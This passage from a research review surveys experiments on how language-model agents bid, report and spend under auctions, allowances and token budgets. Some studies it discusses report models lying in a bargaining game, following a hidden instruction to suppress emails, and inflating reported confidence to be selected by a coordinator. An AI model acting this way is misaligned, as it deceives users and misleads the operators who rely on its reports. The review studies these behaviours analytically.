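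This evidence bears only indirectly on allowances, because the prizes were lives saved and policies funded, never computing time or credits that the model could use. The experiment also measured how well a model worked, whereas an allowance mainly affects whether it requests something. In that respect, the choices that produced the rankings resemble a decision about an allowance more than the essays do.

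### Incentives in the prompt and in the payoff

An operator can either mention a reward or write it into the rules that determine the outcome. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared both kinds of incentive across six simulated situations and 13,590 runs. The runs used six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

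Their bargaining game resembles the problem of honest requests. Two agents each have a private valuation and state a number, and the game divides 100 tokens in proportion to the stated numbers. An agent with a valuation of 10, facing an honest rival with a valuation of 90, gets 10 tokens if it tells the truth and 50 if it claims 90. The researchers subtracted a penalty for misstatement from the agent's payoff, which they set at 0, 80 or 250. At 80, lying broke even in the most unequal pairings, and at 250, lying could never increase the payoff.

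At the highest penalty, five models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B barely changed its behaviour. It was the only model in the group that did not reason before answering, and Zaman and colleagues suggest that it did not work out the trade-off. With only one such model, they cannot tell whether the lack of reasoning was the cause.

In four other situations the incentive was verbal. For example, an assistant that sorted email had a hidden instruction to suppress messages on certain topics, and the prompt also described how the company measured its performance. The next table shows how strongly manipulation depended on the incentive, on the framing (from forbidding manipulation to allowing it) and on how much manipulation would help. Each number is the average size of the change across models, on a standardised scale.

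| Situation | Kind of incentive | Incentive | Framing | Difficulty without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Penalty in the payoff | 0.250 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Committee | Winning or losing a contest | 0.181 | 0.327 | 0.603 |
| Sorting email | Verbal | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.017 |
| Village fund | Verbal | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.023 |
| Debate | Verbal | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Sales | Verbal | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

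Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives have no effect unless they are part of the structure of the task. The incentive column seems to support this, but they also warn that numbers from different situations are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a row support it less clearly. In the committee, the supposedly binding incentive had the weakest effect of the three factors. In the email task, the verbal incentive had about three quarters of the effect of framing. That is an average over six models, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.203) and Grok 4 (0.187) responded clearly and the other four scored no higher than 0.042.

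The bargaining result is still strong evidence that several models respond to a penalty when it is part of a payoff they can calculate. The evidence for the claim about verbal incentives is weaker, because each situation used only one kind of incentive. A direct test would state a penalty in the prompt for one group and include the same penalty in the payoff for another.

Whether an allowance is a verbal or a structural incentive depends on what the agent's score includes. If the score covers only this week's task, a warning that the system will refuse requests next week is a verbal incentive, even if the system strictly enforces the limit. If the score covers both weeks, the limit is part of the payoff, but the agent may still ignore it. Wang and Xu's experiment deducted charges directly from the score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept incurring them when it had to write programs.

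Direct instructions were often more effective than incentives. In the village fund, six agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute each round. Grok 4 contributed all of its tokens when the prompt prohibited manipulation and less than 1 on average when the prompt allowed it. Zhou and Ackerman found that appealing to a model to do well worked, but offering it a prize it preferred did not. An operator might therefore restrain an agent more easily by telling it to request the resource only when its need is high than by explaining what unspent credits will buy. Such an instruction would not restrain an agent whose user had told it to take as much as possible.

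### Motivation, choice and effort

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 small tasks. They treat the ratings as behaviour and make no claim about inner experience. When the models rated a task again, the two ratings agreed closely (correlation 0.88).

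In separate sessions, a model offered two tasks was also more likely to choose the one it had rated higher. When it made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. The researchers stopped each of these runs after the model chose, before it did the task. The ratings also correlated with the quality of models' work, as judged by a language model, at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked for them.

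Those correlations leave most of the variation in quality unexplained, and motivation may not be the cause of the part they do explain. The tasks varied widely and included explaining code and counting to a billion. A model may rate tasks highly when it can do them well, and the type of task alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in ratings. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

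In another, more comparable experiment, Nahum and colleagues added a sentence to the same task. Promising the model 1,000 dollars for success raised its motivation rating. This and other encouraging sentences had mixed effects on effort and quality, while sentences that called the task pointless or hopeless reliably lowered both. These results largely agree with those of Zhou and Ackerman, whose models did not write better for a preferred prize but did write worse for a harmful one.

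Threatening models with a loss of money increased effort and quality more than promising them money did, in every model except Llama 3.1. The threat may have signaled that the task was important, much like the direct appeal in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Zhou and Ackerman did not test threats of loss, and they used newer models, so the two studies do not show whether the loss itself mattered.

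Incentives had their clearest positive effect on models' choices. Attaching a promise of money or a threat of punishment to one of two tasks made models considerably more likely to pick it. A request is also a choice, so this result is relevant to allowances. But the promise rewarded the task the model picked, whereas an allowance would require the model to turn down something useful now for a later benefit, possibly in a run where it has no memory of the decision.

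## How language models bid and report in auctions and allocation mechanisms

In Nahum and colleagues' experiment, a promise of money influenced which task a model picked, but nothing in the task determined how large that influence should have been. Bids in auctions are easier to judge because theory gives the best bid for a stated value, so researchers can measure how far a model's bid is from the best one. Most of these tests last a single round, and any money the model does not spend counts towards its score immediately.

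### Why honest bidding is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's profit is its value for the item minus that price, and the losers get nothing.

Suppose an agent values a slot at 10, and its strongest rival bids p.

- If p is below 10, a bid of 10 wins and earns 10 − p. A higher bid earns exactly the same, because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. A bid below p gives up the profit.
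- If p is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and earns nothing. A bid above p wins, but at a loss of p − 10.

No other bid does better than 10, whatever the rivals do, so the auction is strategy-proof. In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays its own bid, so an agent can profit only by bidding less than its value. How much less it should bid depends on its rivals. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the bidder's value.

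### Five models compared with theory and with people

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; last revised September 2026) tested five models in seven auction settings. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model. The prompt gave each bidder a value, or a noisy estimate of one, and told it to maximise its expected profit. For comparison, the researchers reconstructed human bidding from the summary statistics of older laboratory experiments.

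The table gives the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In the last column, the bidders' values share a common component, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 24.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
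| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% |

In the basic second-price auction, values ranged from 0 to 49, so GPT-4o's 8.7% error is about 2 units on an average value of 24.5.

Shah and colleagues' main claim is that the auction formats that are harder for people are also harder for language models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before they answer. Like people, all three strayed much further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. People also bid more accurately when the price rises step by step and bidders drop out, and so did these models wherever there were enough bids to tell.

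For GPT-4o, 8 of the 10 pairs of private-value formats came in the same order as for people. A random ranking of the five formats would match at least that many pairs about 12% of the time. The gap between first-price and second-price auctions is much firmer evidence than the full ranking.

The models also made different mistakes from people. In the basic second-price auction, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were above their value. When the models' bids were more than 2% off, GPT-4o's were too low 81% of the time and Gemini's always were, while Claude's were too high about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o bid low even though these auctions had no later round to save for, so an operator who gave it an allowance could mistake its low bids for thrift.

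GPT-5-mini, the only model of the five that reasons at length, bid almost exactly the theoretically optimal amount when it knew its own value. In the step-by-step auctions, it stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure, so there were no bids to score. It did worse in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a noisy estimate. The bidder who overestimates the most tends to win these auctions, so a sensible bidder corrects for that. GPT-5-mini's bids were off by about 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules.

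Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, made large errors in every auction. It found the second-price auction harder than the first-price one, while people find the first-price auction harder. The other three models are also old now. If GPT-5-mini is typical of newer reasoning models, they will rarely get a simple second-price bid wrong.

### The same outcome from different bids

An allocator often sees only who won and at what price. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid auction with three bidders, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Their example uses values of 40, 65 and 90. They ran 30 trials with each of two models, and the bidder who valued the item most won in all 60.

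Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and it bid its exact value only once. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of honest bidding does not automatically carry over to language models.

Strategy-proofness guarantees that a bidder cannot gain from a false bid, and nothing in the experiment contradicts this. If the rivals bid 40 and 65, a bidder wins and pays 65 with any bid from 75 to 100, so Llama 3.1 8B neither gained nor lost by its errors. The experiment did contradict the further prediction that agents will bid exactly their value because no other bid earns them more. However, the average winning bid was only about 1 below the true value, so the failure was smaller than one might infer from the 1 in 30 figure.

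Errors of this size would matter if the values were closer together. Suppose the strongest rival valued the item at 85 instead of 65, and both bidders made independent, normally distributed errors with the spread that Albayaydh and Zhao measured. The bidder with the lower value would then win about a quarter of the time. An operator who checked outcomes only when values were far apart would not foresee this.

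Llama 4 Scout's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model bid its exact value, 90, in all 30 trials, so the trials apparently repeated one problem. In an earlier run, the model looked less truthful because the software took the first number in each answer as the bid instead of the last.

### Computing the best bid and choosing another

A wrong bid can come from a bad calculation or from a failure to act on a good one. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, separated the two by giving six small reasoning models everything they needed. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each one saw a value and a short menu of bids with the estimated chance of winning at each, and had to choose the bid with the highest

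chance of winning × (value − bid).

If a bidder values an item at 10, and bids of 4, 6 and 8 win 30%, 60% and 80% of the time, the expected profits are 1.8, 2.4 and 1.6, so 6 is the best of these bids.

On menus built from eBay closing prices, the researchers first made each model reason for exactly 768 tokens. Wrong answers then cost 7–17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned. For five of the six models, arithmetic errors explained little of this loss. Much more often, the model ranked the best bid first in its reasoning but picked another. Wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, and its position in the list did not explain this.

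Cutting the reasoning short caused some of the problem. When five of the models could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens, they recovered 91–100% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning. An operator who caps reasoning to save tokens may therefore get worse bids, and a tendency towards the highest bid would drain an allowance. But Khaleti and colleagues gave the models no balance, so their experiment does not show whether a low balance would have corrected this tendency.

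### Ranked lists instead of bids

Some mechanisms use neither money nor credits. Schools and hospitals often fill places from ranked lists, and the best-known method, deferred acceptance, works like this when each school has one place:

1. Every applicant applies to the school at the top of its list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next school on their lists. A school can drop the applicant it was holding if it prefers a new one.
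4. The process stops when no applicant has anywhere left to apply or everyone has a place.

In deferred acceptance, acceptances stay provisional until the end, so an applicant loses nothing by trying its favourite school first, and an honest list is always at least as good as a false one. Honest lists are also always at least as good under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap the places for which they have priority. A third method, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, improves the result for applicants by setting aside priorities that don't help the applicants who hold them. It is not strategy-proof, so a false list can sometimes get an applicant a better place, although the applicant would need to know a lot about other people's lists to tell when.

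*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared matching mechanisms with free negotiation between language-model agents in simulated markets for jobs, high-school places and nursery places. The mechanisms generally gave more efficient matches and also more stable ones, meaning that fewer pairs would have preferred each other to the partners they got.

The models were also substantially more honest than people in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version. But their honesty did not follow the incentives closely. Participants can gain by lying under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance but not under top trading cycles, yet top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful lists.

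The models may simply report their preferences as given most of the time and make more mistakes when the rules are confusing. This is a simpler explanation than that they worked out that lying was useless, in which case top trading cycles should have produced at least as much honest reporting. An honest list is therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to incentives. Hoshino and colleagues cite recent experiments in which human participants also reported honestly at high rates under the efficiency-adjusted method.

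Ranked lists also omit how much each participant needs a slot, which an allowance is meant to reveal. A laboratory with a need of 10 and one with a need of 1 may both rank tonight's slot first, and their honest lists will look the same.

### When reported confidence decides who is chosen

Models are less honest when reporting higher confidence gets them selected. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents that had each found material in answer to a search query. Each agent reported how confident it was that its material was relevant, and a coordinator used only the material from the two that reported the highest confidence. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four on small Qwen models.

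The researchers held each agent's material fixed and recorded its initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under one of three sets of payoffs. Across 200 queries, this gave 1,200 reports per condition. The changes in the table are relative to the neutral request, and the last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in reported confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
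|---|---|---|
| None (neutral request) | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from being selected, plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Simply asking agents again changed their reported confidence by an average of 0.185, up or down, so the reports were noisy to begin with. But no agent crossed the cutoff until being selected brought a benefit.

The accuracy score reduced the exaggeration by about two thirds. It pays

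1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the material proves relevant and 0 if not. On its own, this score makes the agent's true confidence the best report, and an agent that overstates its confidence by d loses d² on average. With a benefit from selection added, exaggeration pays whenever the benefit exceeds d².

In the experiment, the benefit of being selected was 1. An agent with a true confidence of 0.5 that needed to report 0.7 to be selected would lose 0.04 in accuracy by exaggerating and gain 1. An agent that knew the cutoff and cared only about its payoff would therefore almost always have crossed it. The 48.4% that stayed below the cutoff either were more honest than the incentives required or had not worked out which report would maximize their payoff.

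A further test gives the second explanation some support. The agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report, and 75.3% then crossed the cutoff with the same accuracy score. These agents also saw their rivals' reports, which may explain part of the rise. Still, an agent that calculates better may exaggerate more when the rules reward exaggeration.

Changing the rules worked much better. Crossings fell to 2.1% when the payoff subtracted the benefit of selection, leaving only the accuracy score. They fell to 0.8% under Zhou and colleagues' own mechanism, which also deducts what the other agents lose when an agent displaces them and adds credit for material that proves relevant. Both rules depend on the operator knowing how much selection is worth to the agent. In a simulation where software chose the report with the highest payoff, and the operator's estimate of that worth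 was off by 5%, the selection matched the honest one only 46.5% of the time under the new mechanism and about 15% under the simpler rule.

These results show that models respond strongly to the benefit of being chosen, at least when the prompt states the payoff. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, in which a preferred prize did not make models write better, because raising a number is easier than improving an essay and here the number directly affected selection. The agents may also have treated the payoffs as instructions to follow, but this makes no practical difference to an allocator because the reports are inflated either way.

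The experiment confirms that agents exaggerate to be selected, but it does not test whether an allowance would restrain them, because the accuracy score and the subtraction both applied in the same round as the report. Zhou and colleagues' proof also assumes agents that maximise only their current payoff. Such an agent could respond this strongly to being selected now and still exaggerate freely under an allowance, where exaggerating now matters only in later rounds.

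### An auction for the right to speak

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, combined an auction, training and a token budget in one system, which they call DALA. A group of agents answers a question together, and each holds part of the necessary information. Because long discussions use many tokens, the agents bid for the right to speak:

1. A version of GPT-4 drafts a message for each agent.
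2. A trained network predicts how well the team will do if the agent sends the message.
3. Software turns the prediction into a bid. It measures how far the prediction lies above the round's average, in standard deviations, and divides the result by the message's length. An agent whose prediction is not above average bids zero and stays silent.
4. The auctioneer picks the messages with the highest total bids that fit within the round's token cap. The cap is the remaining budget divided by the remaining rounds, or a fixed limit if that is lower.
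5. During training, each winner loses reward equal to a multiple of the bids it displaced.

Suppose two messages are both one standard deviation above average, but one has 50 tokens and the other 200. The short message gets a bid of 0.02 and the long one 0.005. The agent then sends its full message, a summary or only keywords, depending on the size of the bid.

Fan and colleagues compared budgets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A single agent without discussion used about 150,000 tokens, so the smaller budget was tight. The table gives the range across four subject areas.

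| What the agent did | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the full message | 2–7% | 31–49% |
| Sent a summary | 16–28% | 39–42% |
| Sent keywords | 30–49% | 9–21% |
| Stayed silent | 33–40% | 3–6% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents learned when to keep quiet. The results differ greatly between budgets, but the cap could have produced most of the difference. When the budget is tight, DALA warns agents to write less, automatically shortens their messages and forces them to be silent. The table does not separate silence the agents chose from silence the system imposed.

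The bid formula gives another reason for doubt, because it has no term for the remaining budget. Given the same messages and predictions, the software would compute the same bids with 100,000 tokens as with 1,000,000. The budget could still have affected the bids through the trained network, which predicts results over the rest of the task. That would require Fan and colleagues to have given the network the balance as an input or trained it separately for each budget, and the main text reports neither.

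The 3% rate of silence with the large budget is also puzzling. The predictions in a round cannot all be above their average, so at least one agent should stay silent in every round. With five agents, the rate would be at least 20%. A rate of 3% would require more than 30 agents, or a system that did not exactly follow the published formula.

Another comparison gives better evidence of learned restraint. When Fan and colleagues removed the charge for speaking from the training reward and kept the other settings the same, average token use rose from 3.2 million to 6.2 million. Accuracy also fell, by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 8 on a set of school maths problems. So the system did learn to say less because of the charge. But the charge applied immediately to each winning message, so an agent could learn to avoid it without considering how the saved tokens could be used later.

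An experimenter could settle this by recording what each agent tried to send before the system shortened or blocked anything, and by varying the displayed balance while keeping the enforced cap the same. Any difference in the attempted messages would come from the displayed balance. Even a positive result would mostly concern the trained network and the software around it, because the language model did not decide how much to bid, as with Yan and colleagues' controller.

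### What a single round leaves out

The hardest part of using an allowance is working out what money is worth, and one-shot auctions avoid it by fixing that value in advance. The model's instructions are to maximise its value minus the price, so each unit of money saved is immediately worth one unit of value. A credit in an artificial currency, however, is worth only what it will buy later. In Berriaud and colleagues' model, the best second-price bid is therefore the agent's need divided by the shadow price, which is the value of having one more credit to spend later.

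The agent in this example has a need of 10 and enough credits to bid as it likes. The table compares its best bid with the one-shot rule of bidding exactly its need.

| Later value of one credit | Best bid | Highest rival bid | Result of bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Wins, but gives up 16 later to gain 10 now |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | Wins and gains 2 overall |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | Loses a slot worth 10 that would have cost only 6 |

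A model that always bids 10 would score perfectly in a second-price test like Shah and colleagues', but it would make a mistake in the first and last rows. A one-shot test has no balance and no later round, so it cannot show whether the model would adjust its bid.

Showing a model the results of earlier auctions does not close the gap. Shah and colleagues tried this with sealed bids and found no meaningful learning, but their bidders did not have a single budget to spread across the auctions. Telling the model what a credit will be worth later and checking whether it divides correctly would test only its arithmetic. To test whether an agent will give up something now for a later entitlement, a researcher has to let it keep what it saves, then vary what those savings can buy while holding its current need constant.

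## What agents do with balances that carry over many rounds

Some longer experiments let agents keep what they don't spend. In most of them, the researchers varied a price, a rule or an instruction, but not the size of the balance. The main exception is a simulated town in which randomly selected agents received extra money.

### Extra money that stayed unspent

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave 100 agents wallets and bank accounts in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They worked shifts, bought food and could pay one another. Some owned businesses and could set prices. The agents had no score to maximise, and Regmi and colleagues do not describe a penalty for running out of money.

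In each of nine runs, the researchers picked 20 agents at random and gave each of them 5,000 rupees after one simulated day. The other 80 agents had the same town, shops, prices and events, so the groups differed systematically only in the grant. About 13 simulated days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees since the grant, compared with 1,896 for the others. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the grant and could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, according to research that Regmi and colleagues cite.

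This is the clearest evidence of hoarding in these experiments, but the agents were hoarding only if spending would have served one of their goals. They attempted only about one purchase a day. An agent that spent 1,896 rupees every 13 days could live for more than five months on 24,300 rupees, roughly the median wealth in the standard runs, without earning anything. If most agents could already buy everything they wanted, extra money was worth almost nothing to them, and a sensible planner would also have left it in the bank. The poorest agents could still have responded in a way that the average doesn't show.

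Inertia may explain the result better than thrift does. The agents changed prices only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. In a separate comparison, increasing the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold raised business revenue 4.6 times, while wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. The agents seem to have kept to their routines whatever happened to their own or their businesses' money. Regmi and colleagues suggest testing whether a reminder that owners can raise wages would change this, but they did not run that test.

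The behaviour may also be specific to Qwen, the only model tested with the cash grant. In the standard town, replacing Qwen with another open model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered median wealth by 23% and doubled the failure rate of economic actions. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but only six pairs of runs tested this, and the researchers tried the cash grant only with memory switched on.

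An allowance relies on the agent giving up minor requests when it can't afford them all, so taking money away would be a more useful experiment than giving a grant. A grant can show whether an agent spends more when it has more.

### Energy that agents spend by thinking

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which energy was scarce for some agents. Five agents, each built on a different small open model, shared an economy for 30 rounds. In each round, they recommended actions to one another and then chose to answer a multiple-choice question, donate energy or do nothing. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents who solved the same question split the reward.

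Thinking and writing used up energy. The cost of a model's output was

C = 0.015 · T · S^α,

where T is the number of tokens it generated, S is its size in billions of parameters and α is normally 0.5. At that setting, 10,000 tokens cost 300 units for a model of size 4 and 450 for one of size 9. An agent that reached zero stopped acting unless another agent donated energy to it. The prompt told agents to stay active and, in the competitive version, to maximise their own energy. It also stated the price of a token.

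In one variant, Hansen and colleagues set α to 0, which charged every model 150 units for 10,000 tokens. This halved the charge for the three smallest models and cut it to a third for the largest. The table compares the two versions, averaged over five competitive runs of each. The token counts are approximate because they come from dividing the energy spent per round by the charge per token.

| Model | Rounds active, size-based price | Energy earned per unit spent, size-based price | Energy earned per unit spent, flat price | Tokens per round, size-based price | Tokens per round, flat price |
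|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 4,230 | 4,370 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 2.13 | 3,470 | 3,660 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 2.76 | 4,670 | 4,730 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 1.74 | 7,780 | 7,650 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 10,020 | 10,220 |

At the flat price, both larger models earned more than they spent, and all five agents stayed active for all 30 rounds. The larger models were still the least efficient. These results contradict the claim in the abstract that larger models spent more than they earned even at the flat price.

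Qwen3.5-9B's token price was three times as high under the size-based rule, but it wrote only about 2% fewer tokens per round. No other model changed its output by more than about 5%. The agents knew the price and were told to stay active, yet most of the difference in survival came from how much each model usually writes and what its tokens cost. Models this small may be unable to shorten their reasoning on request.

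The agents may have shown some restraint in their choice of actions. At the higher price, Qwen3-8B did nothing in 10% of its decisions and Qwen3.5-9B in 14%, while both always acted at the flat price. An agent that does nothing saves the tokens it would have used to answer a question, but it still pays for the discussion and the decision, and it earns nothing. The agents may have been responding to a low balance, or they may have judged the questions too hard to be worth the cost.

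Hansen and colleagues also removed the agents' memory of past rounds. The share of attempts at the hardest questions then rose from 38% to 57% in the competitive version, and they conclude that memory helps agents judge risk. Memory did make the agents more cautious, but it may not have made them better at managing energy. Without it, four of the five agents earned more per unit spent, and Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for an average of 12.6 rounds instead of 5.2. Results varied widely between runs, so these gains may be due to chance too.

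In a further variant, agents had 6 questions per round to choose from instead of 12, with the same starting energy. The three small models again stayed active throughout the competitive runs and still earned 1.16 to 1.48 units per unit spent. Qwen3-8B lasted 9.2 rounds and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7.2. Average spending fell by 16.5 units per round, but about half of the saving came from the decision stage, where agents had a shorter list to consider, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect thrift.

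The instruction to survive doesn't seem enough to explain any saving in this economy, because agents with the same instruction gave energy away in a cooperative version, where the goal was to maximise the group's total energy. Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of five runs, which never happened to it in the standard competitive runs. Nearly all donations went to the two larger models. Qwen3.5-9B earned back only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so keeping it running reduced the total the donors were supposed to maximise. Changing the goal clearly changed what agents did with their balances, but it didn't make them good at pursuing the new goal.

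Hansen and colleagues never removed the survival instruction from the Energy Society, so its agents may have been obeying that instruction rather than responding to their balances. In the simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents lose energy at every step and die at zero, but the prompt gives them no survival goal, and starting energy differs between experiments. The Energy Society would need to both drop the instruction and vary starting energy to separate the two explanations.

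### Paying for priority

Prices had a clearer effect on behaviour in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three agents, A, B and C, shared one graphics processor (GPU), and each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of computing cost 30 dollars each, and the next 24 cost 150 dollars each. Every agent started with 180 dollars, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and received 500 dollars when it finished that stage. Agents could not borrow, so they could start a stage only if they had enough money for it. Their goal was to finish both stages while spending as little as possible.

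An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue. It could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. The guarantor could benefit only if the favour was returned.

The queue began as A, B, C. If nobody used a guarantee, the three first stages would use 18 of the cheap hours, leaving too few for a second stage. A second stage would then cost 600 dollars, but each agent would have only 500, so nobody would finish. If A and C helped each other, they could run in the order A, C, A, C, use exactly 20 cheap hours and both finish. B would never start, because its first stage would cost 900 dollars.

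Agent A guaranteed C in four of six trials and never guaranteed B, which was already next in line. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to follow the full sequence and both finish their jobs. When each guarantee cost 80 dollars, the alliance lasted only for the sequence A, C, A. By then A had finished its job and had nothing to gain from paying to help C.

A appears to have weighed gains and losses competently. It lost nothing from a free guarantee, because it had to go to the back of the queue anyway, and when there was a fee, it paid for the chance of an earlier second stage. In some logs, however, A said that its own profit would be the same either way and that it was disrupting its rivals because it had nothing to lose. With six trials, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour was planning.

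Huang and colleagues report fewer "monopolization failures" when guarantees cost money. They count a failure when some agents use up all the cheap hours and another can't finish. After the sequence A, C, A, four cheap hours remained, still too few for B's first stage. The fee therefore reduced completed jobs from two to one without helping B.

The experiment varied the fee but not the balance, which was so large that paying the fee never put A's own job at risk. After its first stage, A had 500 dollars and needed 120 for its second at the low price. Paying the 80-dollar fee reduced its profit but left it with 420. If the bonus had been 180 dollars instead of 500, paying the fee would have left A with 100, too little for its second stage. Comparing A's choices under the two bonuses would show whether it took into account the money it still needed for its own job.

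### Early and late spending in a card game

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of four matching animals. Players buy cards at auction or make hidden offers for one another's animals. The final score is the total value of a player's completed sets multiplied by the number of sets. Leftover coins add nothing, so money is useful only for what it can buy before the game ends, as with an artificial currency. A player with no coins stays in the game and can still earn money by auctioning cards. The prompt contains the rules and an instruction to win and maximise expected score. It doesn't mention survival or suggest saving.

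The researchers tested seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs over 242 games, each lasting 50–60 turns. They measured how aggressively an agent bid by dividing each bid by the value of the complete set. The next table compares this ratio early and late in the game for the players with both figures. It also gives the share of each agent's bids made when no rival had bid since its own last bid, and its median points scored per coin spent.

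| Player | Early bid ratio | Late bid ratio | Bids with no new rival bid | Points per coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 2.49 | 21.7% | 1.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.22 | 0.65 | 6.8% | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.07 | 2.08 | 78.5% | 0.23 |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 0.06 | 1.92 | 58.7% | 1.55 |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 0.11 | 1.55 | 67.0% | 1.46 |

Gemini 3 Flash bid nearly ten times as aggressively late in the game as early on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's bidding didn't change. DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also bid more later on, but earned only about 0.7 points per coin. Müller and Müller see the best models' increased bidding as well-timed spending, because completing another set multiplies the whole score.

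Agents could produce the same rise by always bidding the same fraction of their balance, without planning for later turns. Each player starts with 90 coins and receives payouts of 50, 100, 200 and 500 as the four donkey cards appear, so the average amount of money per player grows from 90 to 940 coins, a little over tenfold. An agent following this rule would raise its bids by about as much as Gemini 3 Flash did. To distinguish this rule from saving, the researchers could give players all 940 coins at the start and see whether they still held back.

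Bids that don't answer a new rival bid are also hard to interpret. Raising one's own standing bid can simply waste coins, as when DeepSeek went from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds in which nobody else bid. But an auction ends only when all bidders pass in the same round, so an agent may raise its own bid to discourage the others. Most of the two successful programs' bids were raises of this kind, and Müller and Müller warn against treating the rate of such bids as a measure of failure.

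Other results suggest more clearly that some models neglected their balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid more money than it had in 1.2% of auctions, although the prompt showed its balance and explained the penalty for doing so. In one game, it made a hidden offer for a goose when it had no money left, so any positive counter-offer could beat it. The three programs never bid more than they had. All the language models ran at a low reasoning setting, so newer models or ones that reason more may avoid these mistakes.

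Low spending did not guarantee good results either. Claude Haiku 4.5 bid an average of 0.31 times the set value and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.36 times, but Flash Lite got about twice as many points per coin. An agent that habitually bids low can seem to be pacing itself, judging by its total spending, while it misses the cards that matter. Verbosity confuses the results in the Energy Society but is less of a problem here because tokens cost no coins. The two best language models were Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which wrote about 80.

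### When wealth follows information

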